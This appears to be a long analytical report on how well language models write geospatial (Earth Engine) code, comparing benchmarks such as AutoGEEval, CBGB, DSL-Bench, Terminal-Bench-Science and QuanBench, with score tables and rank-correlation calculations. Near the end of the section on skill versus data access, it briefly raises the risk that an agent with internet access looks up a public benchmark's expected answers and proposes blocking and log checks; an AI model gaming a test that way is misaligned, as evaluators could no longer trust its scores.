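A larger frozen copy of the data can still test some of an agent's ability to find and choose images. *EO-Gym* (2026) gives agents 35 tools and a local collection of more than 660,000 files, indexed by place, date and sensor type. An agent can look for earlier images or switch from an optical sensor to radar, and the files don't change between tests. The collection is a tiny part of Earth Engine's 90 petabytes. For a benchmark with a fixed list of tasks, it may be enough to store the images that the reference solutions use and some plausible wrong choices, such as the older Sentinel-2 collection.

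Frozen data also become outdated. If reprocessing corrects a fault in the images, the frozen copy keeps the fault, and its stored answers describe the Earth a little less accurately than the current archive does. This matters little when testing programming skill, but it matters more when testing whether an agent can work with today's catalogue, functions and documentation.

For benchmarks that use live data, the makers can store the reference solution as a program and rerun it before each evaluation. All models should run within a few days of the rerun. But automatic updates can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose a reference solution from 2021 uses `COPERNICUS/S2_SR`, and the July 2021 images are later reprocessed under the newer rules, which add 1000 to each band. The rerun returns 0.53 for the healthy crop instead of 0.80. Unless someone checks the result, 0.53 becomes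 the new reference output, and every script that correctly handles the added constant fails.

An expert should therefore check every stored answer that changes by more than the tolerance. A second reference solution that uses a different method or collection would help, because an error like this one would make their answers differ. Reruns also catch retired functions, because the reference solution crashes when it calls one.

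Slonim and colleagues date the published GeoKTools answers to 23 September 2026 and warn that later reruns may give other values. Other benchmark maintainers should do the same, and change the version number whenever a question or answer changes. UnivEARTH shows why version numbers matter. Slonim and colleagues cite the ACL 2026 paper for the benchmark, but they use the 140 questions from the first version and compare their results with that version's 33%. The ACL paper has 408 questions, and its best result with code is 64.5%, by Claude 4.5 Sonnet after two rounds of feedback. A reader who sees only the name "UnivEARTH" could easily take 33%, 64.5% and 93.6% as progress on the same test, although they come from two sets of questions and two different kinds of test.

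## Whether general coding skill carries over to geospatial scripts

Anyone choosing a model for Earth Engine scripts will probably look at general coding leaderboards first, since they cover far more models than any geospatial benchmark does. These leaderboards are enough for choosing between two models if the one that ranks higher on general coding also ranks higher on geospatial scripts. But someone deciding whether to trust a script without checking it needs to know whether models score as high on geospatial scripts as on general coding.

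The usual measure for rank is Spearman's rank correlation. Sort the same n models by their scores on each test, and let d be the difference between a model's two positions. If there are no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Suppose a general test ranks four models A, B, C, D and a geospatial test ranks them B, A, C, D. Two models have moved by one place, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if every geospatial score were 40 points lower, because the formula uses only the ranks. Four models are too few to prove much, since they have only 24 possible orders and unrelated rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24.

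*DevBench* (2026) reports correlations between performance on different kinds of everyday coding task, for nine models in six programming languages. Understanding what code is for had a correlation of 0.74 with continuing a pattern in existing code, but only 0.16 with calling library functions. Earth Engine scripts consist largely of library calls, so the weaker correlation is a reason to doubt that general rankings will carry over to them.

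Level is harder to measure, because a lower score may only mean that the second test is harder. The cleanest method would be to write tasks in pairs. In one task, the model could calculate the mean NDVI of clear pixels in plain Python, using lists of red and near-infrared values with cloud flags. In the other, it would do the same calculation on Earth Engine images. A model that passes the plain version and fails the other can do the programming but lacks the domain knowledge. None of the benchmarks described so far has such pairs, so comparisons of level between them are only suggestive.

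### Eighteen models in April 2025

AutoGEEval ranks models on 1,325 single-function tasks, but its ranking is dated. Wu and colleagues chose 18 models that were prominent in April 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of them.

| Model | Type | Parameters, billions | pass@1, % | Rank at pass@1 | Rank at pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | general | 671 | 71.55 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | general | not published | 65.36 | 2 | 1 |
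| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | general | 685 | 65.28 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | general | not published | 63.92 | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | code | 32 | 61.28 | 5 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 671 | 60.23 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | general | not published | 59.02 | 7 | 10 |
| GeoCode-GPT-7B | geospatial | 7 | 58.58 | 8 | 7 |
| Code Llama 7B | code | 7 | 56.98 | 9= | 9 |
| o3-mini | reasoning | not published | 56.98 | 9= | 5 |
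| GPT-4o mini | general | not published | 55.02 | 11 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | general | 32 | 54.42 | 12 | 12 |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 32 | 53.74 | 13 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | code | 7 | 51.25 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | general | 7 | 49.36 | 15 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | code | 3 | 46.49 | 16 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | general | 3 | 33.58 | 17 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | code | 16 | 31.40 | 18 | 18 |

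Wu and colleagues didn't run a general coding test on the same models, and no one seems to have published a rank correlation between models' scores on general and geospatial code. Developers publish HumanEval scores for their own models, but they use different prompts and settings, so a correlation calculated from those scores would be rough.

The correlation between the two rank columns, calculated from the table, is 0.85, even though they cover the same models and tasks and differ only in the number of attempts. With five attempts, QwQ-32B rises seven places and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B falls six. So even if a general coding test's rankings correlated this closely with AutoGEEval's, it would still misplace some models by several ranks.

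The available HumanEval results suggest that general coding skill and performance on geospatial scripts are only loosely related. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) describes o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 as outstanding on HumanEval. When AutoGEEval scored models on their first attempt at each task, DeepSeek-R1 came sixth, and o3-mini tied for ninth with Code Llama 7B, each solving 755 tasks. Code Llama 7B is a small model from 2023, and few programmers would consider it as good as o3-mini at general coding.

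The AutoGEEval tasks probably explain much of this. Each one needs a single Earth Engine function, and the header includes its name, so a plain call is often enough and there is little to reason about. Code Llama's answers were the shortest, at 3.6 lines on average. On CBGB, where a question usually takes several steps, Cardille and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning versions of models did better than those without reasoning. General ability seems to affect geospatial scores when the tasks require it, which most AutoGEEval tasks don't.

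Two models have scores that can be roughly compared across HumanEval and AutoGEEval. GPT-4o falls from 90.2% on HumanEval to 59.0% on AutoGEEval, and Qwen2.5-7B falls from nearly 80% to 49.4%. Both lose about 30 points, so the gap between them stays at about ten. This is consistent with models keeping their rank but not their level of performance, although any two models would keep their order half the time by chance.

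A drop of 30 points is large for tasks that require less programming than HumanEval. The most likely cause is missing knowledge of Earth Engine, which is consistent with the tests by Jain and colleagues, where GPT-4o had trouble with rare cloud-service functions. Faulty tasks and strict comparisons may also account for some of the drop.

A newer model can also do worse. DeepSeek-V3-0324, the March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3, solved 83 fewer tasks than the original on the first attempt. This drop of 6.3 percentage points is too large to be explained by the choice of tasks. Multiplying each model's failure rate by the share of its failures that were parameter errors gives about 21 such errors per 100 attempts for the original and 28 for the update, which accounts for the whole drop. Wu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek didn't aim the update at this kind of code. Before upgrading a model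 because of its general coding score, a team should rerun its geospatial tests.

Single functions are a narrow basis for ranking models. In June 2025, Hou and colleagues tested 24 models on AutoGEEval++ and found clear differences between its single-function, combined and themed tasks. The project's leaderboard has separate columns for the two benchmarks. This layout is sensible because a model that ranks well on single functions may rank lower when a script has to chain them.

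### General code training or geospatial training

Wu and colleagues conclude that models already have mature programming skills and that developers should now work on domain knowledge "rather than further reinforcing general coding skills". Their own table helps test this conclusion because it includes Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models both with and without extra training on code.

| Size | Qwen2.5, pass@1 | Qwen2.5-Coder, pass@1 | Difference |
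|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 33.6 | 46.5 | +12.9 |
| 7 billion | 49.4 | 51.3 | +1.9 |
| 32 billion | 54.4 | 61.3 | +6.9 |

The code version did better at every size, by an average of 7 points. By the same estimate as above, parameter errors also fell at every size, and at 32 billion parameters that drop accounts for about 5 of the 6.9 points gained. Wu and colleagues treat these errors as a sign of missing domain knowledge, yet extra training on code reduced them. That code probably included some Earth Engine scripts, so the training wasn't purely general, but this comparison is still the best evidence in the table that coding skill carries over.

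The study's comparison between types of model suggests the opposite, since general models ranked above code models. But none of the code models has more than 32 billion parameters, while the general models include DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. Size also complicates the comparison between DeepSeek's own models. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 came last, 40 points behind DeepSeek-V3, but Wu and colleagues tested the version with 16 billion parameters, about a fortieth of DeepSeek-V3's size. Size doesn't fully explain the result, since Code Llama 7B is even smaller and scored higher, at 57%, but the result is still weak evidence about the effect of code training.

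Comparing GeoCode-GPT-7B, Wuhan University's 2024 geospatial version of Code Llama 7B, with the original model tests the effect of specialised training. GeoCode-GPT-7B scored 58.58% on AutoGEEval and Code Llama scored 56.98%, a difference of 21 tasks out of 1,325. In a paired comparison, that difference would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if there were fewer than about 115 tasks that one model solved and the other didn't. There were probably more, because the two models make such different errors.

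Wu and colleagues think the gain was small because the training covered many kinds of geospatial code, such as scripts for ArcGIS, and so diluted the Earth Engine material. The errors suggest an additional explanation. These are estimated failures per 100 first attempts, again from the published error shares:

| Type of failure | Code Llama 7B | GeoCode-GPT-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter error | 34.4 | 32.0 |
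| Invalid answer | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Syntax error | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| All failures | 43.0 | 41.4 |

The geospatial training seems to have prevented more than six failures per 100 attempts but caused almost five others by making the model worse at writing valid Python. GeoCode-GPT wrote the longest answers of any model, at 11.8 lines, and Wu and colleagues suspect that long answers contain too many comments. If explanatory text slipped into the code, it could have caused many of the syntax errors. With those errors fixed, the score could be as high as 63%, so the training method may be more effective than the measured score implies.

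Even 63% would leave GeoCode-GPT well behind DeepSeek-V3. However, GeoCode-GPT took about four seconds per task and ran on one graphics card, so an organisation could use it without sending confidential data to another company.

Some evidence also supports specialised training for narrow jobs. GTChain (2025) is a version of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B trained on synthetic examples of GIS tool use. Han and colleagues list its score as 32.5% higher than GPT-4's, in relative terms, on GTChain's own benchmark. GTChain was trained on examples that resembled the test and GPT-4 was not, so the result doesn't show that GTChain has more geographic knowledge. But such training may suit a firm that runs the same few tools every day.

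For everything else, the evidence favours strong general models. Kao and colleagues' trained version of Llama 3.1 8B crashed less but was no more accurate when it answered. Slonim and colleagues cite an atmospheric science benchmark where fine-tuned specialist models did worse than general reasoning models. A specialised model is also limited by its base model. GeoCode-GPT inherited the limits of a 2023 model, and repeating the training on a better one takes time and money. I expect that a strong open model from 2026 would score much higher with the same training, but most of that score would come from the base model.

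Instructions can also give a general model domain knowledge while it works. Han and colleagues gave six general models a Python workspace with open-source geospatial libraries and a few fixed rules. One rule requires the model to print the column names, data types and CRS before it writes any analysis. GIS tables often have columns such as `ACSHHBPOV`, for the poverty rate, which a model could not guess from coding skill alone. The rule eliminated errors from guessed column names and clearly improved the output of the smallest model. Another rule lists the available packages, because models otherwise tended to write code for ArcGIS, which needs a licence.

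Han and colleagues also let an expert add hints about the method, such as a threshold or the order of steps, and found that agents completed about as many tasks without them. This suggests that general models can often get a workflow to run once they can see the data. Expert advice may still help, because a completed task can have the wrong output.

### One model in four set-ups

In October 2026, Slonim and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, and then Gemini 3.8 Flash, changing what each model could use. The four set-ups were the same as on UnivEARTH: the model alone, with basic tools (web search, map look-ups and offline Python), with Google's geospatial tools, and as part of Google's full agent, which also plans before it starts.

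The geospatial tools come in bundles that Slonim and colleagues call skills, each with written guidance on how to use its tools. The model receives a short description of every skill and loads the ones it needs, so a long list of tools doesn't crowd its input. Large images and tables stay in a separate workspace, where the model can inspect them or process them with its own Python code.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 44 CBGB questions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first and Gemini 3.8 Flash second. Each figure is an average of three runs.

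| Set-up | Easy (15) | Intermediate (20) | Difficult (9) | All (44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 24.4 / 22.2 | 8.3 / 11.7 | 11.1 / 0.0 | 14.4 / 12.9 |
| Basic tools | 22.2 / 26.7 | 13.3 / 21.7 | 0.0 / 3.7 | 13.6 / 19.7 |
| Geospatial tools | 100 / 100 | 78.3 / 81.7 | 74.1 / 81.5 | 84.8 / 87.9 |
| Full agent | 95.6 / 97.8 | 80.0 / 81.7 | 77.8 / 77.8 | 84.8 / 86.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores either 14% or 85% on CBGB depending on the set-up, so a single score from a general coding leaderboard could not predict both results. Planning made no real difference, probably because CBGB's questions already specify most of the analysis.

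Changing the model mattered much less than changing the tools. The two Gemini models were never more than about 6 points apart overall, while the geospatial tools added around 70 points. The gap between the models was small partly because both were capable models from the same company. When Pothuri and colleagues gave six more varied models the same 128 basic GIS tools, success rates on GISAgentBench ranged from 12.3% to 32.7%. The choice of model still matters, especially when the model has to choose the method itself.

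Geospatial tools also raised scores sharply on the other benchmarks. On the open-ended problems in GeoExpertQueries, the models scored only 2.3 and 3.3 out of 100 with basic tools, but 50.8 and 52.2 with the geospatial tools. On GeoKTools, scores rose from about 40 to about 85, although its questions favour Google's tools because experts wrote the templates around them.

### Skill or access to data

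The jump on CBGB combines the effects of at least three things: access to the satellite data, ready-made tools that handle details such as coordinate systems, and the written guidance in the skills. The set-up with basic tools had no way to reach the data, because its Python environment had no network connection and no Earth Engine library. Even an expert who knew every function in Earth Engine would fail most of CBGB under those conditions, so the jump doesn't show that general models can't do geospatial work without specialised tools.

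Slonim and colleagues deliberately gave the model no network connection. With one, it could have fetched satellite images itself, either through Earth Engine or from public storage, making it harder to distinguish general tools from geospatial ones. Scores would also have depended on whether outside services were overloaded or blocked requests. They add that widely used chatbots run Python without a network connection by default, so the comparison is fair for someone deciding between such a chatbot and Google's agent. But a programmer's real alternative is a coding agent on a computer with internet access, and they leave that test to future work.

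The missing experiment would add two set-ups between the ones they tested, with the same model throughout:

| Set-up | Can reach Earth Engine | Written geospatial guidance | Ready-made geospatial tools | CBGB score, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tools | no | no | no | 14 to 20 |
| Ordinary coding agent | yes | no | no | not measured |
| Coding agent with guidance | yes | yes | no | not measured |
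| Google's geospatial tools | yes | yes | yes | 85 to 88 |

The ordinary coding agent would have Earth Engine's Python library, a working account and the public documentation. If it scored 80%, access to data would explain nearly all of the jump, and general coding skill would carry over well. If it scored 30%, most of the jump would come from the guidance and the ready-made tools. The score of the set-up with guidance would then show whether the guidance or the tools mattered more.

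No one seems to have published this test with current models, but the original CBGB results from 2025 come close. With error feedback and up to three attempts, the best model scored 71% without any of Google's special tools. That is about four-fifths of the way from Gemini 3.1 Pro's 13.6% with basic tools to its 84.8% with geospatial ones. The comparison is loose because the 2025 models benefited from extra attempts and 71% is the best result from several of them, but they were also much weaker than the 2026 models. I suspect that a current coding agent with an Earth Engine account would score above 71% on its first attempt, and that most of the jump from 13.6% to 84.8% comes from access to data.

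Results from another field also suggest that an open environment helps. In *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark on reconstructing images from scientific measurements, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code passed 32 of 57 tasks on an ordinary computer, where it could install packages and explore files. The best model in a restricted environment passed 17.

To answer the question about rank as well, the experiment should include at least a dozen models with a wide range of general coding scores, all tested in the same month and with the same harness. With only 44 questions, many models would score too close together to rank, so CBGB would need more questions or harder ones. It would also need safeguards against cheating, because an agent with internet access might find the expected answers to a public benchmark. The evaluators could block those pages and check the agent's record to confirm that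 it calculated each number.

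## Evidence on transfer from other specialised fields

GPT-4o scores about 30 points lower on AutoGEEval than on HumanEval. Its training data may contain less geospatial code, the tasks may be longer, the model may lack geospatial knowledge, the checker may be stricter, or some tasks may be faulty. Geospatial benchmarks alone can't separate these causes because they differ from general benchmarks in several of these ways at once. Benchmarks in other fields have different combinations of these possible causes, so they can help rule some out, since a cause that is absent from a benchmark can't explain its low scores.

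### Eighteen languages built for single fields

Earth Engine users write ordinary Python or JavaScript, but many fields have a language of their own. Verilog describes digital circuits, Solidity defines contracts on a blockchain, and Lean expresses mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In November 2026, Zhou, Ye and colleagues tested models on 18 such languages in *DSL-Bench*. To choose the languages, they sorted 13,045 research papers into application domains and picked one language for each.

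Seven models made one attempt per task without seeing any examples. They ranged from the tiny Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-v3.2 and GLM-4.7, and didn't include closed models such as GPT or Claude. For every language, the checker first tests whether the language's own tools accept the program, then whether the program does what the task requires, for instance by simulating a circuit or comparing the results of a database query.

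The tools accepted 31.4% of the programs, but only 11.6% of all programs were correct, so more than six in ten accepted programs were wrong. These failures resemble the silent errors in Earth Engine scripts, and a developer who only checks that the code compiles would miss them.

The averages differ enormously between languages. The table shows ten of them, with the share of correct programs averaged over the seven models.

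| Language | Used for | Tasks | How the checker tests meaning | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDScript | video games | 30 | runs the script in a game engine | 47.1 |
| Verilog | digital circuits | 156 | simulates the circuit | 42.4 |
| Dafny | programs with proofs of correctness | 166 | checks the proof | 21.7 |
| Structured Text | factory controllers | 31 | checks interface and properties | 19.8 |
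| Verilog-A | analogue circuits | 36 | simulates the circuit | 5.1 |
| Behavior Tree XML | robot behaviour | 588 | checks structure and data flow | 0.7 |
| SysML v2 | models of engineered systems | 90 | checks dependencies and meaning | 0.2 |
| Nextflow | bioinformatics workflows | 83 | checks structure and data flow | 0 |
| UFL | equations in scientific computing | 25 | compares the equations symbolically | 0 |
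| OpenQASM 3 | quantum circuits | 397 | checks the circuit | 0 |

To compare the influence of the language with that of the model, Zhou and colleagues treated each score as a sum:

score = overall average + language effect + model effect + remainder

The language effect accounted for 77% of the variation in correct answers and the model effect for 8%. The choice of model still mattered. Averaged over all 18 languages, DeepSeek-v3.2 got 18.4% right and Qwen3-1.7B only 5.0%. The model effect is small partly because every model failed in three of the languages, so their scores could not differ there.

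The language effect also includes other differences between the sets of tasks, above all their difficulty. The paper's cited source for GDScript is a free beginners' course, while the Lean tasks seem to come from mathematics competitions. Most models would do better on beginners' exercises in any language. *DSL-Bench* is therefore good evidence that a score in one specialised field is a poor guide to the score in another, but it can't show which languages are inherently hard.

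### Seventy tasks from researchers' own work

Terminal-Bench is a general benchmark that gives an agent a computer to control by typing commands. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes version 2.0, which has 89 tasks inspired by real work. In August 2026 its developers released Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which has 70 tasks from scientists' own research. The agent has to produce a concrete result, such as an analysis, a simulation or a proof, and tests written for that task grade the result.

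Researchers submitted 920 proposals. Reviewers approved 464, contributors turned 386 into working tasks, and 70 passed the final reviews. The reviewers checked the science and the tests, and they also required that the best current systems couldn't solve the task easily. The scores should therefore be read as results on tasks chosen partly because they were difficult for those systems.

Each model attempted every task three times. Claude Opus 5 scored highest in August at 30.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 22.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 21.4%. The team reports that every model it had also tested on Terminal-Bench 3.0 scored more than ten points lower on the science tasks, and says this gap was deliberate.

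The table compares the science scores with three versions of the general benchmark. The column for version 2.1 comes from R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026), which collects figures reported by OpenAI. The other columns come from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page as it stood in October 2026. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 |
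|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 58.2 | 68.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | | 64.8 | 63.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 42.7 | | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8 | 34.6 | | 22.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4 | 34.1 | | 21.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | | | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.5 | | | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.3 | | | 3.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scores 66 points lower on science tasks than on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but only 12 points lower than on version 3.0. Benchmark makers keep replacing tasks that have become too easy, so the gap mostly reflects how recently they did so and which models they used to judge difficulty, rather than how much harder science is than general computing. The gap has disappeared for the newest models in the table. Claude Opus 5.5 scores about the same on science tasks as on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and GPT-6 Astra scores ten points higher on science tasks.

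OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the best score rose from 30% to 68% within weeks of the benchmark's announcement. Part of the jump may come from task selection, because the reviewers calibrated difficulty against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which lowers those two models' scores. A later model wasn't part of that calibration and may solve some tasks that exposed a weakness in the earlier ones. Still, the rise is too large to be only a side effect of selection.

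The harness also affects scores. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 40.0% on the public leaderboard but 52.6% in Anthropic's own test, according to Vellum, a company that reviews new models on its blog. This 12.6-point difference is as large as the gap between Terminal-Bench 3.0 and the science tasks. The two sources are closer for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 68.1% on the leaderboard and 64.6% in the OpenAI figures reported by Vellum.

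Snorkel AI gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 68.1 ± 3.2. The 3.2 is one standard error, not a 95% margin, and its calculation assumes that the 210 runs are independent, although they cover only 70 tasks. If the three runs on each task always agreed, the 95% margin would be about 11 points, and GPT-6 Astra's five-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 could easily be due to chance.

Eight of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science are in the Earth sciences, with five in geoscience and one each on the atmosphere, the ocean and the environment. One task uses the same satellites as the Flevoland script. The agent receives Sentinel-2 images of 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet, taken through the melt season, and must follow a written expert protocol to classify how each lake drained. The protocol spells out conventions that the agent would otherwise have to know, so the task mainly tests whether the agent can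 apply them to images.

On the October leaderboard, the 17 models passed an average of 20.6% of their runs on Earth-science tasks and 20.1% on all tasks. The reviewers picked hard tasks in every field, which would make the averages roughly similar even if Earth science were harder for agents than other sciences.

### Quantum circuits and 3D vision

Older benchmarks for specialised code introduced most of the kinds of sources that newer ones use. DS-1000 took data-science problems for seven Python libraries from the forum Stack Overflow, BioCoder drew on bioinformatics repositories, and SciCode adapted problems from scientists' research. ScienceAgentBench takes its 102 tasks from 44 published papers, and nine experts validated them. Two more recent benchmarks use repositories and papers to build much shorter tasks, each requiring a single function.

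In *QuanBench*, Guo, Wang and Zhao (2025) tested nine models from 2023 to 2025 on 44 quantum programs. For each program, the model gets a description and writes a Python function that returns a circuit, which is a sequence of operations (gates) on quantum bits. Guo and colleagues adapted 42 of the programs from GitHub and two from Stack Overflow, and used only repositories created after 2023 to limit contamination.

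Quantum circuits give random outputs, so the checker can't simply compare two numbers. For many tasks it simulates the circuit and compares the probability *p* of each possible output *x* with its probability *q* in the reference solution:

D = Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))

D is 0 when the probabilities are identical, and the circuit passes if D is below 0.05. Suppose the reference solution returns 0 and 1 equally often. A circuit that returns them 60% and 40% of the time has a D of about 0.02 and passes, while one that returns them 70% and 30% of the time has a D of about 0.08 and fails.

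DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with a pass@1 of 38% and a pass@5 of 50%. With 44 tasks, the margin of error on the 38% is about 14 percentage points either way. Both models are now far behind the best ones.

Guo and colleagues also compared each circuit with the reference solution directly, using a measure called process fidelity:

F = | Tr(U₁† × U₂) / d |²

U₁ and U₂ are matrices that describe what the reference circuit and the generated circuit do to every possible input, d is the size of the matrices, Tr adds up the diagonal, and † turns U₁ into the matrix that undoes it. F is 1 if the circuits do the same thing to every input. But most programs start from one fixed input, usually all zeros. Take the task of making one quantum bit return 0 or 1 with equal probability. A programmer can use the gate called `h` or a quarter turn with the gate called `ry`:

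U₁ = 1/√2 × [1, 1; 1, −1]  U₂ = 1/√2 × [1, −1; 1, 1]

Both turn a starting 0 into exactly the same state, so both solve the task. But multiplying the matrices gives [1, 0; 0, −1], whose diagonal adds up to 0, so F is 0. This explains why DeepSeek-R1's correct circuits had an average fidelity of 49%, while its failed ones had 51%. As with CodeBLEU on GIS scripts, closeness to one stored solution is a poor sign of correctness.

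*Benchmarking PhD-Level Coding in 3D Geometric Computer Vision* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces GeoCodeBench, which tests code for 3D computer vision tasks such as working out shapes and camera positions from photographs. It does not cover maps and is unrelated to the similarly named GeoCode-Bench of Hou and colleagues. Li and colleagues took 100 functions from code published with 2025 research papers and removed the body of each. The model receives the text of the paper and the rest of the file and fills in the missing function. The checker compares its outputs with those of the original function on ten test inputs.

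GPT-5 scored highest of the eight models, at 36.6%. The score is the average share of tests passed per function, so a function that passes five of its ten tests gets half credit. The share of functions that passed every test can't be higher than 36.6% and is probably lower.

### Whether models keep their rank

Few studies correlate general and domain scores across many models. The closest is DomainCodeBench, a 2026 conference paper on whether the models that perform best in general also perform best in specific domains. Li and colleagues summarise its finding as "limited generalization of top models to specialized domains".

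*DSL-Bench* has no general coding test, but it does measure how similarly models rank across fields. Zhou and colleagues calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order in all 18 languages and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. They found a W of 0.43, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.39 between pairs of languages. Some of the disagreement comes from languages in which nearly every model scored zero, leaving most models tied.

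The science leaderboard gives a more favourable picture. Using the published scores of its 17 models, the ranking on Earth-science tasks has the following rank correlations with the rankings in the other fields:

| Field | Tasks | Rank correlation with Earth sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 19 | 0.89 |
| Physical sciences | 17 | 0.85 |
| Engineering | 9 | 0.74 |
| Mathematical sciences | 17 | 0.63 |

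These are much higher than in *DSL-Bench*, probably because the models' overall scores vary much more, from 3.3% to 68.1%, which makes their order easier to establish. The agents also work in an ordinary computer environment in every field instead of switching to a new language. Mathematics results predict Earth-science results least well. Grok 4.7, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all rank well in Earth science and near the bottom in mathematics. With only eight Earth-science tasks, a single run can move a model in the middle of the table by a place or two, so the difference between 0.89 and 0.85 is not meaningful, but the one between 0.89 and 0.63 may be real. For choosing an agent for satellite analysis, results on biological or physical data would therefore be more useful than results on proofs and optimisation.

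For general coding, the evidence is thinner. Across the five models with scores on both Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the science tasks, the rank correlation is only 0.3. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model, is second of the five on the general benchmark and last on science. But an old benchmark that strong models have nearly solved is a bad basis for choosing among them, and four of the five score between 82% and 89% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where small changes in the harness can reorder them. The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard, for example, has Claude Opus 4.8 at 74.6%, four points below the figure in R&D World's chart. If the two Claude models are given their scores from Anthropic's harness, the correlation rises to 0.56.

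Two models can also rank in the opposite order on different specialised benchmarks. Code Llama 7B beat Qwen2.5-7B on AutoGEEval's single-function tasks but came last on QuanBench with 4%, while Qwen2.5-7B got 13%.

Even the newest models rank differently in different fields. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, compared models in November on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology and materials science. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they describe it as bad at software engineering.

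### Testing the five explanations

None of these benchmarks isolates a single cause of low domain scores, but each can exclude something.

| Benchmark | What can't be the main cause of its low scores | What the design can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| *DSL-Bench* | unfamiliar-looking syntax | rare training data, field knowledge and hard tasks |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | faulty tasks | field knowledge, long tasks and deliberate selection for difficulty |
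| *QuanBench* | long tasks, outdated function names | field knowledge and strict checks |
| GeoCodeBench | long tasks, all-or-nothing scoring | difficult programming and details missing from the paper |

Models can score low even when the tasks are short. QuanBench and GeoCodeBench test one function at a time, like HumanEval, and the best models of 2025 still failed most of the tests. One GeoCodeBench function computes the difference between two frames from a special type of camera. It takes only a few lines, and all the tested models got it wrong. Length surely adds to the difficulty of Terminal-Bench-Science and GISAgentBench, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

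**Rare training data** is harder to assess, because the companies that build models seldom publish what they train on. In *QuanBench*, several models called a gate named `cu1`, which newer versions of the quantum library Qiskit have replaced with `cp`. This is the same kind of error as using an outdated Earth Engine dataset name. But of the four groups of errors that Guo and colleagues identified, outdated names were the smallest and wrong logic was the largest. They used the same Qiskit version for all tests, which reduced outdated-name errors, so the share could be higher in everyday use.

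More training data can hurt when it covers an older version of the language. Models asked for SysML v2 often wrote fragments in the style of SysML v1, which has a similar name but a different notation, probably because their training data included plenty of v1 material. Old Earth Engine scripts that mask clouds with `QA60` could cause the same kind of error.

If models score poorly only because they have seen too few examples, supplying documentation should help. Zhou and colleagues tried this on five languages with low scores: SysML v2, Verilog-A, UFL, Behavior Tree XML and Terraform, which configures cloud services.

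| Help given | Change in correct programs, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Documentation or examples before writing | +8.0 |
| Feedback from the checker, then a repair | +3.8 |
| Documentation before writing, then feedback, more documentation and a repair | +16.3 |

Documentation and feedback together worked much better than either alone, and larger models gained more. The five languages had started at around 6% or less on average, and even after these gains roughly four programs in five were still wrong. The feedback came from the benchmark's own evaluation, which a programmer with a new task wouldn't have. Scarce data therefore explains some, but far from all, of the low scores for these mostly small models.

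The comparison of languages gives some support to missing field knowledge as an explanation. Zhou and colleagues estimated how much specialised knowledge each language requires from its terminology and the number of its own functions. Languages that require more tended to have a lower share of correct programs, with a correlation of −0.51, which would explain about a quarter of the variation between languages. However, the plausible range for the correlation runs from −0.77 to −0.01, and the result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the four such factors tested.

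Verilog and Verilog-A have similar syntax, but Verilog describes circuits that switch between 0 and 1, while Verilog-A describes voltages and currents that vary continuously and have to obey physical laws. Models got 42% of the Verilog programs right and 5% of the Verilog-A ones, so familiar syntax isn't enough. The comparison doesn't prove that physics is the obstacle, because models may have seen the Verilog tasks in training. Those tasks come from a benchmark that has been public since 2023, whereas Zhou and colleagues built the Verilog-A tasks themselves.

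In GeoCodeBench, Li and colleagues tested whether written knowledge helps by giving the models the whole paper, the paper up to the end of its method section, or no paper. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 scored about the same in all three conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did best with the shortened paper, and two other models gained from more text. This suggests that GPT-5 wasn't held back by lack of access to the method's description. Either it couldn't turn the description into working code, or the tests depended on details found only in the original code. The second explanation is plausible because a paper rarely specifies every convention, such as the direction of an axis or the order of two rotations, and the checker accepts only the original function's output.

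Documentation helped much more in Jain and colleagues' tests of cloud-service calls. A specification fully determines whether a call is valid, but a method section helps only if the model can work out the program from it.

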